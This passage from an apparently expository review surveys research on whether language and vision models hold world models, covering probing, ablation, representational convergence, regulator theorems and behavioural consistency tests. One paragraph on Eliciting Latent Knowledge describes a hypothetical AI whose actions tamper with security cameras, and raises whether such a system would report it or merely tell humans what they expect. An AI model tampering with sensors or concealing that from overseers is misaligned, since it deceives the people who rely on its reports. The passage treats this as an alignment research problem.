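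To test whether the models had started to use the grid, the researchers removed the directions the probe used from the activations at the fruit names in the final walk. They repeated this with newly trained probes, up to 20 times, partly because a network can restore information that an edit has removed. For comparison, they removed equally large components in random directions. The harm from removing the grid, relative to the random removal, was significantly greater with 16 worked examples than with none in 12 of 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five grids.

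Most of the measured change comes from the random removal used as a control. For Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid, removing the grid information typically cut the probability of the right answer by about 11% without worked examples and 10% with 16, while the random removal cut it by about 20% and 5%. Worked examples therefore made the model much less sensitive to the random removal, but no more sensitive to losing the grid. Across all 15 combinations, the random removal always did less harm with worked examples, while removing the grid did more harm in only eight. Even so, the model may well depend on the grid more than on other information once it has worked examples.

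Models can also learn a shortcut from worked examples. On the four-by-four grid, the six pairs and the new word use up 13 of the 16 fruits, so a model that has learned never to repeat a fruit has only three left to choose from. Matsutani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the final walk, which destroys its information about the grid. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled walk, so much of their improvement probably came from elimination. Shuffling hurt GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus much more, so elimination alone can't explain their gains. Their developers don't release these three models' parameters, so outside researchers can't run interventions on the models with the clearest gains.

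The September study suggests that the February failures don't reflect a fixed limit on what language models can do with newly defined structure, because at least the stronger models can use it once they have seen worked examples. But the study also supports the distinction Lepori and colleagues drew, since the probe's score was about the same whether or not the model could do the task.

### One mechanism for several tasks

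A model could use a representation for one narrow purpose without having anything like a general record of a situation. If it has a world model, different tasks should depend on the same representation. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested this for representations of what other people think and want. Psychologists call the ability to attribute such mental states theory of mind. This ability also helps with pragmatics, which is understanding language beyond its literal meaning, such as recognising irony.

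The researchers adapted a method neuroscientists use to find brain regions. In one of their stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, so Tom has a false belief about where they are. In a matching story, a printed bus schedule is out of date. Both contain outdated information, but only the first involves someone's belief. In each of 20 models, the researchers found the units (up to 1% of the total) whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story, and set those activations to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units whose activations differed least. They repeated the procedure with stories about irony and deceit, economic games and moral responsibility.

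On average, removing the selected units made the models worse at both theory of mind and pragmatics, by 0.25 and 0.30 on the scale used in the statistical analysis. Removing the control units did about three quarters as much damage, so most of the drop had little to do with mental states. The remaining effects, 0.06 and 0.07, were small but statistically credible, which is some evidence that the two kinds of task share a mechanism.

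Other results make it harder to say what that mechanism does. The researchers had predicted that scores would fall more on pragmatics than on general language tests, but the data didn't clearly support this. Removing the units chosen with the stories about irony and deceit, which are closest to pragmatics, didn't have the expected effect either. Removing the units that responded to false beliefs or to the economic games affected Kim and Schuster's boxes task about as much as theory of mind and pragmatics, even though the boxes task contains no people.

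The shared units may therefore help the models keep track of things in general. To answer a question about Tom, a model must represent both where the keys are and where he thinks they are. A more precise intervention would change only the model's representation of Tom's belief, from the bowl to the drawer, without changing its representation of where the keys are. The model should then predict that Tom will look in the drawer. If he says "Great place for my keys", it should also interpret this as referring to the drawer.

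## Comparing a model's categories with human categories

A model that keeps Mara's boat separate from Joe's may still sort things into kinds differently from people. It might group boats with bridges rather than cars, because boats and bridges both appear in sentences about rivers. Engineers usually write ontologies as hierarchies, in which a boat is a vehicle and a vehicle is an artefact. One way to compare a model's categories with people's is therefore to extract a hierarchy from its activations.

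### Extracting a hierarchy

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tried this with several versions of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and a text that fits it. The researchers began with ten categories from a standard set of small photographs: aeroplane, ship, car, truck, bird, cat, dog, deer, horse and frog.

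The researchers gave CLIP a phrase for each kind, such as "a photo of a cat", and recorded the list of numbers it produced. A clustering program then repeatedly joined the two closest kinds or groups until everything was in one group. The order of the joins forms a tree. To name a group, the researchers averaged its members' lists and looked for the word whose list was closest to that average. The candidate words came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and included anything linked to a member by relations such as "is a", "has a" or "made of". A group containing cats and dogs could therefore be named "mammal" or "indoor".

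The researchers tested each tree by using it to classify new photographs, starting at the top and taking the closer branch at every fork. With the best version of CLIP, the tree classified 92% of photographs correctly, compared with 95% when they matched photographs directly to the ten kinds. With the weakest version, the figures were 46% and 70%. In that version's tree, the first fork was whether something was a "vehicle" and the next was whether it was "meat".

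The label "meat" on a group of animals doesn't show that the weaker network classes animals as meat. For that tree, the researchers gave CLIP bare names such as "cat". When they used "a photo of a cat" instead, the same network produced a tree that was right 67% of the time, close to the 69% for direct matching. "Meat" was also only the closest word on the list of candidates, and a different list would have given the group a different name. A clustering program returns a tree for any ten lists of numbers, even random ones, so the existence of a tree is no evidence that the network has a hierarchy.

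Keser and colleagues also tested human hierarchies by adding their higher categories to each phrase, as in "animal, pet, cat". The best version's accuracy fell from 95% to 52% with category names from the lexical database WordNet, and to 54% with names from GPT-4. CLIP mostly misclassified the kinds that had technical terms above them, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". The researchers take this to mean that CLIP's knowledge is inconsistent with parts of these hierarchies or doesn't include them. But few photo captions contain "non-mammalian vertebrate", so CLIP may have had trouble with the phrase rather than the grouping.

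### Colours and numbers

Researchers can avoid naming groups if they compare how similar the same pairs of things are for a model and for a person. Colour suits this well because vision scientists have already mapped how people see it. In the CIELAB colour space, each colour is a point in three dimensions, and the distance between two points corresponds to how different the colours look.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the CIELAB colour space with the activations of three language models trained only on text. They placed each of 18 common colour terms in CIELAB at the average position of the colour samples that people had given that name. They then ranked the pairs of terms by similarity, once in CIELAB and once in each model's activations, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. This measure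 is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

The best layer of the model BERT scored 0.26 when the colour terms appeared in ordinary sentences, meaning the rankings agreed on about 63% of comparisons. They agreed mostly on broad groups. In both, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, but the order within such groups didn't match consistently. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this with research suggesting that people communicate warm colours more efficiently.

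Static word embeddings scored 0.23 on the same test. BERT averaged only 0.20 across its layers, so its small lead depends on picking its best layer. The language models had a clearer advantage when the researchers used linear probes to predict CIELAB positions. After subtracting the probes' scores on shuffled colours, BERT's best score was 0.76 and that of another model, ELECTRA, was 0.78, compared with 0.72 for static embeddings. As with the map of the world, much of the structure is already in the statistics of which words occur together.

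Mathematical concepts have exact definitions, which allows a stricter comparison. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* (2025), Kvinge, Coda and colleagues studied operations such as addition and multiplication, which take two items from a set and produce a third. They examined whether the models' activations reflected the geometry of the set, the properties of the two numbers and the algebraic properties of the operation, such as a + b = b + a for addition. They ignored whether the models' answers were right.

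The activations contained a good deal of information about which numbers divide a and b, and sometimes reproduced a patch of the two-dimensional plane. But these representations tended to be local and not very robust. To a mathematician, addition is the same operation for all numbers, so a representation that holds only for some numbers doesn't fully capture the concept, even if it gives correct answers for those numbers.

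### Do networks converge?

If some categories reflect the structure of the world, networks and people might arrive at them independently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this hypothesis, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of one event, and a good enough network can recover the same structure from either.

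The mathematical argument for this assumes an idealised world in which every event z produces exactly one picture x and one caption y. Two pictures then occur near each other exactly as often as the two events do, and so do the captions:

P(xₐ, x_b) = P(zₐ, z_b) = P(yₐ, y_b).

Some training methods produce representations in which the similarity of two items a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

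which measures how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. Because the probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, the similarities are too. In reality, one caption fits many photographs, and Huh and colleagues themselves point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two kinds of data share may limit how closely the representations can agree.

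Huh and colleagues measured agreement using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, a vision model picks out the ten most similar images and a language model the ten most similar captions. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common, so two shared neighbours out of ten would give 0.2. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. They left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

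The evidence is stronger when both models work with text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between pairs of embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They never gave the translator the same text encoded by both models. They trained it to produce lists statistically indistinguishable from the second model's own, preserve the similarities between texts, and recover the original list when translating back. This can work only if the two models arrange texts in a similar overall shape.

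When a translator converted lists from one model, GTR, into those of another, GTE, its output was closest to the list for the correct text, out of 8,192, in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without translation. Some of the other successes are weaker evidence, because GTE's lists already matched those of a third model, E5, without translation. When Jha and colleagues applied translators trained on Wikipedia answers and search queries to medical records, accuracy from GTR to E5 fell from 84% to 1%.

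### What the networks share

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher agreement scores even if they have nothing in common. Many measures give higher scores by chance when the lists of numbers being compared are longer. Networks with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score when only the best match is reported. BERT had the same advantage in the colour comparison.

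To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the choice of layers. If c is a score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

(observed score − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if the observed score is below c. For one common measure, which compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

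*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on distances or similar quantities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each network, it connects all the items with links of the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks share. Agreement on these links also remained after the correction and generally rose with model size.

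Agreement weakened when You et al. also required the lengths of shared links to match, but some of their settings are extremely strict. A link whose length differs by 10% between two networks counts as 0.91 of a match on the most tolerant setting and less than 0.0001 on the next, so two networks with very similar maps could still fail the test on that stricter setting.

A more serious problem is that the nearest neighbours in a small collection may not be very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car. Among 1,024 images, a vision model and a language model may both match the car to the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a much larger collection, the vision model may match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same make of car. When the collection grew from 1,024 to 15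 million items, the share of neighbours common to both models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. Agreement between vision and language held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items.

Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models. Agreement between vision and language models levelled off as the language models' scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rose, though the upward trend partly continued for benchmarks closer to predicting text. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the detail differently.

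Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They used photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with captions of up to 500 words, and compared how the models ranked pairs of photographs by similarity. Within a class, the agreement score between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the score between two vision models. For the average positions of whole classes, it was 84%, with scores of 0.79 for vision and language models and 0.94 for two vision models. Relative to the agreement between two vision models, vision and language models agreed hardly better on broad structure than on detail.

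*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that networks converge as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between networks. The objection seems right, because networks could agree simply by learning from the same things that people chose to photograph and write about. But that common human source would make their categories more likely to match ours, even if their agreement is weak evidence about reality.

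### Translating between ontologies

The match between a system's categories and ours matters in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms, in which case its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

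He proposes finding a mapping φ from the new ontology's states to the old one's. The mapping should let the agent use either model to approximate the other. If the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, its prediction should be nearly the same as the new model's. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. A computer search found a mapping that matches the two ends, matches the second location with the old second and the fourth with the old third, and divides the middle one about equally between the old second and third. If U(t) is the value of an old location t, the value of a new location s is

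U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U(t),

where φ(t | s) is the probability that s corresponds to t. The old values (0, 0, 0, 1) become (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still goes to the right-hand end.

Under the same mapping, an agent that wanted to stand in the second location would end up with values of roughly (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). The middle location would be worth half as much as the goal, which no programmer intended. The method also requires a complete list of states for both ontologies, which nobody has for a language model, and de Blanc notes that the calculation is impractical for large ontologies.

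A 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describes a related problem. An AI system predicts what security cameras will show if it takes certain actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The system's internal model may include the tampering, and the problem is how to train the system to report it. In announcing the report, ARC said that the core difficulty was learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

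*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formal model of a person and an AI that receive the same observations but explain them with different sets of hidden states. The person's answer to "Is there a cat in the room?" depends on the probabilities of the hidden states in the person's model, so it is unclear how to compute an answer from the probabilities of the AI's states. Researchers could train a translator to turn the AI's states into answers, using questions they can already answer, but a translator that predicted what a person would conclude from the camera footage would do as well in training as an honest one. The two would give different answers only when the footage was misleading.

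The problem would be easier if the AI's concepts were already close to ours. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they will be. *Abstractions are not Natural* summarises the hypothesis as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that many different kinds of cognitive system should converge on them. Temperature is a plausible example, since it summarises the motion of very many molecules. An agent that switched from an atomic model of physics to a quantum one would still find temperature useful, so a goal defined in terms of temperature might survive the change.

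*Natural Abstractions* distinguishes this hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical account, which uses redundant information to define which summaries are natural. In Karkada and colleagues' experiment with the months, the season is redundant in this sense because many words carry information about it.

*Natural Abstractions* criticises the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment, while *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. One reason for doubt is that a summary useful to one observer may be useless to another. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's view that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, which for a tick consists of differences in warmth.

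The convergence experiments give the hypothesis some support for broad categories such as cars. They give less reason to expect agreement on finer distinctions, which may include the difference between a working camera and one that someone has tampered with.

### Categories nobody looked for

Most of these comparisons begin with a list that researchers supplied, whether of ten kinds and their possible names, 18 colour terms, or properties of numbers. If CLIP had a category for everything photographed against a blue background, a search through ConceptNet might label it "vehicle" because it contained ships and aeroplanes. A probe can likewise find only a category that someone thought to train it on. Linear probes of Othello-GPT failed until someone tried "mine" and "yours". Counting shared neighbours requires no list, but it produces a single number that doesn't identify the categories.

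Unsupervised methods, such as the sparse autoencoder that Spies and colleagues used on maze-solving networks, find recurring patterns in the activations, which researchers then interpret. But the researcher still chooses which inputs to run through the network and how many patterns to look for. A sparse autoencoder also assumes that each list of activations is a sum of a few patterns. It can miss a category that the network encodes in some other way, or that the chosen inputs never involve.

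Researchers also have to interpret the patterns. In the mazes, they could match patterns to connections between cells because they knew every connection. For a language model, they have to examine the texts in which a pattern is active and describe what those texts have in common, and the best description may be as rough as "meat". An intervention can test a pattern even if people have no word for it. If switching the pattern on changes the output in a consistent way, the pattern reflects some distinction that the model uses.

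## What a model's behaviour implies about its insides

The developers of the strongest models don't release the parameters, so outsiders can only give those models tasks and study the answers. Different mechanisms can produce the same answer, but some kinds of success might require a world model. Researchers have been trying to prove such a requirement since at least 1970.

### The good regulator

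In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that anything that regulates a system both simply and as well as possible must be a model of that system. They concluded that the brain, which regulates an animal's survival, must build models of its surroundings.

In their theorem, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The best regulator makes the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by its entropy,

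H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

For example, S could be the weather, R the setting of a heater and Z the temperature indoors. Suppose that on cold days the heater sometimes runs on high, which gives 20 degrees, and sometimes on low, which gives 17. If 20 degrees is the more common temperature over the year, running the heater on high every cold day would make the temperature vary less. The best regulator therefore never mixes settings that lead to different temperatures in the same weather. It might mix settings that lead to the same temperature, but this has no benefit, so the simplest version uses one setting for each kind of weather. Its action is then a function of the state, R = h(S).

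Conant and Ashby count any such function as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the function can be constant. In a house that stays at 20 degrees without heating, the best regulator leaves the heater off all year, and this definition would still count that constant response as a model of the weather. In the proof, the regulator can also respond directly to the state, so it never has to infer the state from evidence.

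Li and colleagues think the theorem has little immediate use in neural network research, because its premises are unlikely to hold in real settings. A trained network is neither the best possible regulator nor the simplest. Even if it were both, the theorem describes only how actions depend on states, not how the network gets from one to the other.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator does need an internal model. The regulator receives information in two stages, and has to store what it needs from the first before it learns its task in the second. For example, someone might hear the box story, keep only brief notes, and then have to answer a question about it. If two stories imply different probabilities for the arrangements of the boxes, and some possible question has a different best answer for each story, the notes have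 to differ. The shortest notes are the same for both stories if the probabilities are the same. The best notes therefore contain exactly the probability of each arrangement given the story.

A transformer doesn't have to keep a running record as it reads, because attention can access every earlier word when the question comes. This may help explain why Tang and colleagues found no such record of the boxes in the models they studied.

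*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves, from far weaker assumptions, that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensory input. But these beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer could attribute different ones, so the theorem can't settle whether a particular network has a world model that affects its output.

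### Reaching many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can achieve many different goals. The agent's environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. An action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The researchers use "world model" in the reinforcement learning sense, to mean an estimate of these probabilities.

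The agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps, which may include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. Its failure rate is at most δ, meaning that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that a certain action leads to a certain state, a researcher who knows only how the agent acts can calculate an estimate P̂ with

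|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.09. Long goals therefore lower the limit more than near-perfect success does.

The proof works by making the agent choose between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. Before pushing the door ten times, the robot has to commit to aiming for either at most r openings or more than r. If r is 6, the better choice is "more than six", which has a 65% chance of success. If r is 7, the better choice is "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. A researcher who sees the robot's choice switch at seven can infer that a push works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

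The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. A robot whose goal is to open a door on the next step needs to rank pushing above waiting, but it doesn't need to estimate whether pushing works 70% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals reveals nothing about the probabilities.

They also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

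As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. A lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would also meet the theorem's conditions. In practice, such a table would be impossibly large for all but the smallest environments, so a compact network that meets the conditions must encode the information more compactly. But this inference depends on the network's size, which is not part of the theorem.

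The theorem doesn't cover a plain text predictor, which receives no goals and takes no actions in an environment. The result about immediate goals seems closer, since training rewards a language model one token at a time. But it doesn't fit either, because a language model outputs probabilities instead of a single best choice. A perfect one would give the exact probability of every next token after every text, so it would contain a full model of how texts continue. That wouldn't settle whether it also represented the boxes in a story.

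The theorem is more relevant to a chatbot that follows instructions and operates a computer, although the chatbot's environment is neither finite nor fully visible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the theorem's assumptions and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct their environment. To apply either result to a real chatbot, researchers would first have to show that the chatbot succeeds across a suitable range of goals that take many steps.

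### One city block

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test whether a given model's outputs fit a single consistent world. Their tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states and exact rules about which moves are legal, such as a board game or a street map.

In a simple example, four two-way streets surround a city block, and all routes start at the south-west corner. "North, east" and "east, north" both lead to the north-east corner, where a driver can go south or west. A model that never goes back the way it came would continue south after "north, east" and west after "east, north". All its turns would be legal, but it would allow different continuations from the same corner. It would therefore fail what Vafa and colleagues call the compression test, which requires the same continuations after any two routes to the same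 place.

The distinction test compares routes that lead to different places. A driver can go south from either northern corner, so a model that always goes south there makes only legal turns. But it fails the test because it treats the two corners alike, although a driver can go west only from the northeast corner and east only from the northwest one.

Let q(s) be the place route s leads to, L(q) the set of legal continuations from place q, and M(s) the set of continuations the model allows after route s. In practice, a model allows a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. A perfect model has M(s) = L(q(s)) for every route. When routes s₁ and s₂ lead to the same place, the compression test checks whether M(s₁) = M(s₂). When they lead to different places, the distinction test checks whether the continuations the model allows after s₁ but not after s₂ match those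 that are legal from q(s₁) but not from q(s₂).

A program with no world model can still pass a test that checks only its next move. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is legal if the column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards, although it keeps no record of the discs. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up on one of them, so a test has to check sequences of moves that long to tell them apart.

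### Manhattan from taxi rides

Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text contains a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west", but not the map. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

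All three networks seemed to have learned the city's streets. The next turn each rated most likely was legal almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible, even for new pairs of start and destination. The table gives percentages. For the detour columns, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, and the network had to reach the destination from there.

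| Training routes | Location decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 35 / 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 92 | 5 | 37 / 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 / 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

Precision is the share of the network's distinctions between places that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes.

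The researchers also tried to reconstruct a map from 6,400 routes produced by the network trained on random walks. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. As a control, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much more accurate. The network's mistakes were therefore not just random errors by a system with a correct map.

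Part of the problem for the networks trained on shortest routes is what they learned to predict. The tests measure whether a network can identify legal turns, but these networks were trained only on turns along the best route to the destination, so their data never included a driver turning back after a mistake. Vafa and colleagues found that compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets, as one would expect from a network that tends not to turn back. A network could have that tendency and still have a good map.

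Random walks are a fairer test because they include every kind of legal turn. The network trained on them distinguishes places almost perfectly and handles detours well. It scores only 50% on compression, but that test is very strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and failed the network if any turn in them fell below the 1% threshold after the other route. If the continuations averaged 50 turns, the test would check 1,500 turns per pair, and an error rate of one turn in 2,000 would fail about half the pairs. When the researchers checked only the next turn, the same network scored 100%.

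In all three networks, then, a probe could find the driver's location, although the predictions also depended on how the driver had got there.

The tests can also support the claim that a network has a world model. Vafa and colleagues applied them to the two original Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on distinction, and it played almost perfectly after detours. The network trained on human games scored 0% on compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when 10% of its moves were replaced with random legal ones. Probes had already decoded the board less accurately in the second network, so the behavioural and activation evidence agree in this case.

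General language models were also tested in 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements after both in only 21% of cases. We can't tell from this score whether GPT-4 misjudged which arrangements were possible or made a mistake while checking one of the statements.

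### Orbits and forces

A model that has learned how a world works should learn new facts about that world more easily. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this idea to test trained networks, with a method they call an inductive bias probe. They train a network a little further and examine how it generalises, whereas the probes in earlier experiments read activations.

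On the city block, a researcher could give each corner a random label of 0 or 1 and train the network on a few routes, giving each route the label of the corner where it ends. If the network represents routes by where they end, it should give "north, east" and "east, north" the same label, even if training included a label for only one of them. The researcher would repeat this with many sets of random labels and count how often routes to the same corner get the same label and how often routes to different corners get different ones.

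The researchers' main example is the motion of planets. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their elliptical shape, but Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, written as lists of positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had got from Kepler to Newton, they trained it further to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

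F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The predicted forces were poor. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula, to fit these predictions. It returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) for one sample of solar systems and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) for another. It returned Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

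This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the comparison model could tell how heavy the planet is, and someone who sees only the positions can't. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its path hardly depends on its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the further training. Two other experiments avoid the problem better. In one, they rescaled the forces on each planet in our solar system so that mass no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor. In the other, they trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose paths do reveal their masses, and again got a wrong formula.

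The strange formulas show that the network's answers don't follow the inverse-square law, or any other single law across samples. They aren't evidence that the network calculates a cosine of a cosine, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers. Predicting a planet's next position doesn't require calculating the force on it, because a few recent positions already show where it is heading. The network may well represent each planet's position and speed, which would be a world model in the weak sense, without having anything like Newton's explanation of how they change.

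Results from Othello also complicate the conclusion that networks lack world models. After further training on 100 labelled openings, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves was no better than an untrained one at giving the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. It tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. But when the new task was to identify which player had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained transformer, so learning to predict moves had given it useful information about the board. A network can hold that information, as the interventions on Othello-GPT also indicate, and still rely on something else when it learns a new task from only a few examples.

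Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading general models of mid-2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. In the published example, the unlabelled number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Multiplying this number by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212, and the other visible value gives the same result. Anyone who tries Newton's law can therefore fill in every gap. For example, the value at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

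Most of the models' answers were poor. All three had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law, so they more likely failed to recognise where it applied or didn't carry out the calculation 440 times. Neither failure would show that they lacked a representation of the law.

### Simulated worlds and easy questions

Language models can also simulate an environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the result of an agent's action in five text environments. With enough training, the predictions were consistent with one another, and they improved predictably with more data and larger models. Checking actions in such a simulator before taking them raised GPT-4o's performance on WebShop, a simulated online shop, by 5.5%.

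These systems are world models in the reinforcement-learning sense, like Andreas's orrery. But the researchers trained them for this task, so their success shows what language models can learn, not what ordinary training on text teaches them. The benefits also depended on how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered. The taxi networks had the same limitation, since only training on random walks prepared a network for detours.

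Today's best general models are very good at elementary tasks, but not completely reliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Each group tests one simple skill and varies the names, order or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions correctly four times each, the average success rate fell to 85.8%.

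Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in sixteen answers counts as failure. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, so if its mistakes were independent, it would get all sixteen right in about 70% of groups. It did so in 92.4%, so most of its mistakes must fall on the same few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time.

When a model answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same skill, it may have failed to compress what it learned into one general method, or some of the questions may be harder. A model with a general method for following an arrow, for example, should arguably succeed with all four arrows or none. But in one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same question, while the models made few mistakes on the other three. This suggests that something made that question harder, rather than that each model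 had learned its own patchwork of rules.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. A model that miscounts the mugs in an image may still reason correctly from the wrong count. Another 8% look more like reliance on familiar text, because the model answered the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. People also make mistakes on these questions, and few would take that as evidence that people lack world models. Only 63% of the original questions, from which the researchers made the variants, were answered correctly by all four human testers.

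A correct final answer doesn't show whether a model kept track of the problem in its activations or in the reasoning it wrote out beforehand. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for consistent success fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Much of its reliability on mathematical and rule-following tasks therefore depends on intermediate steps that it writes out.

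### Finding the way in a new place

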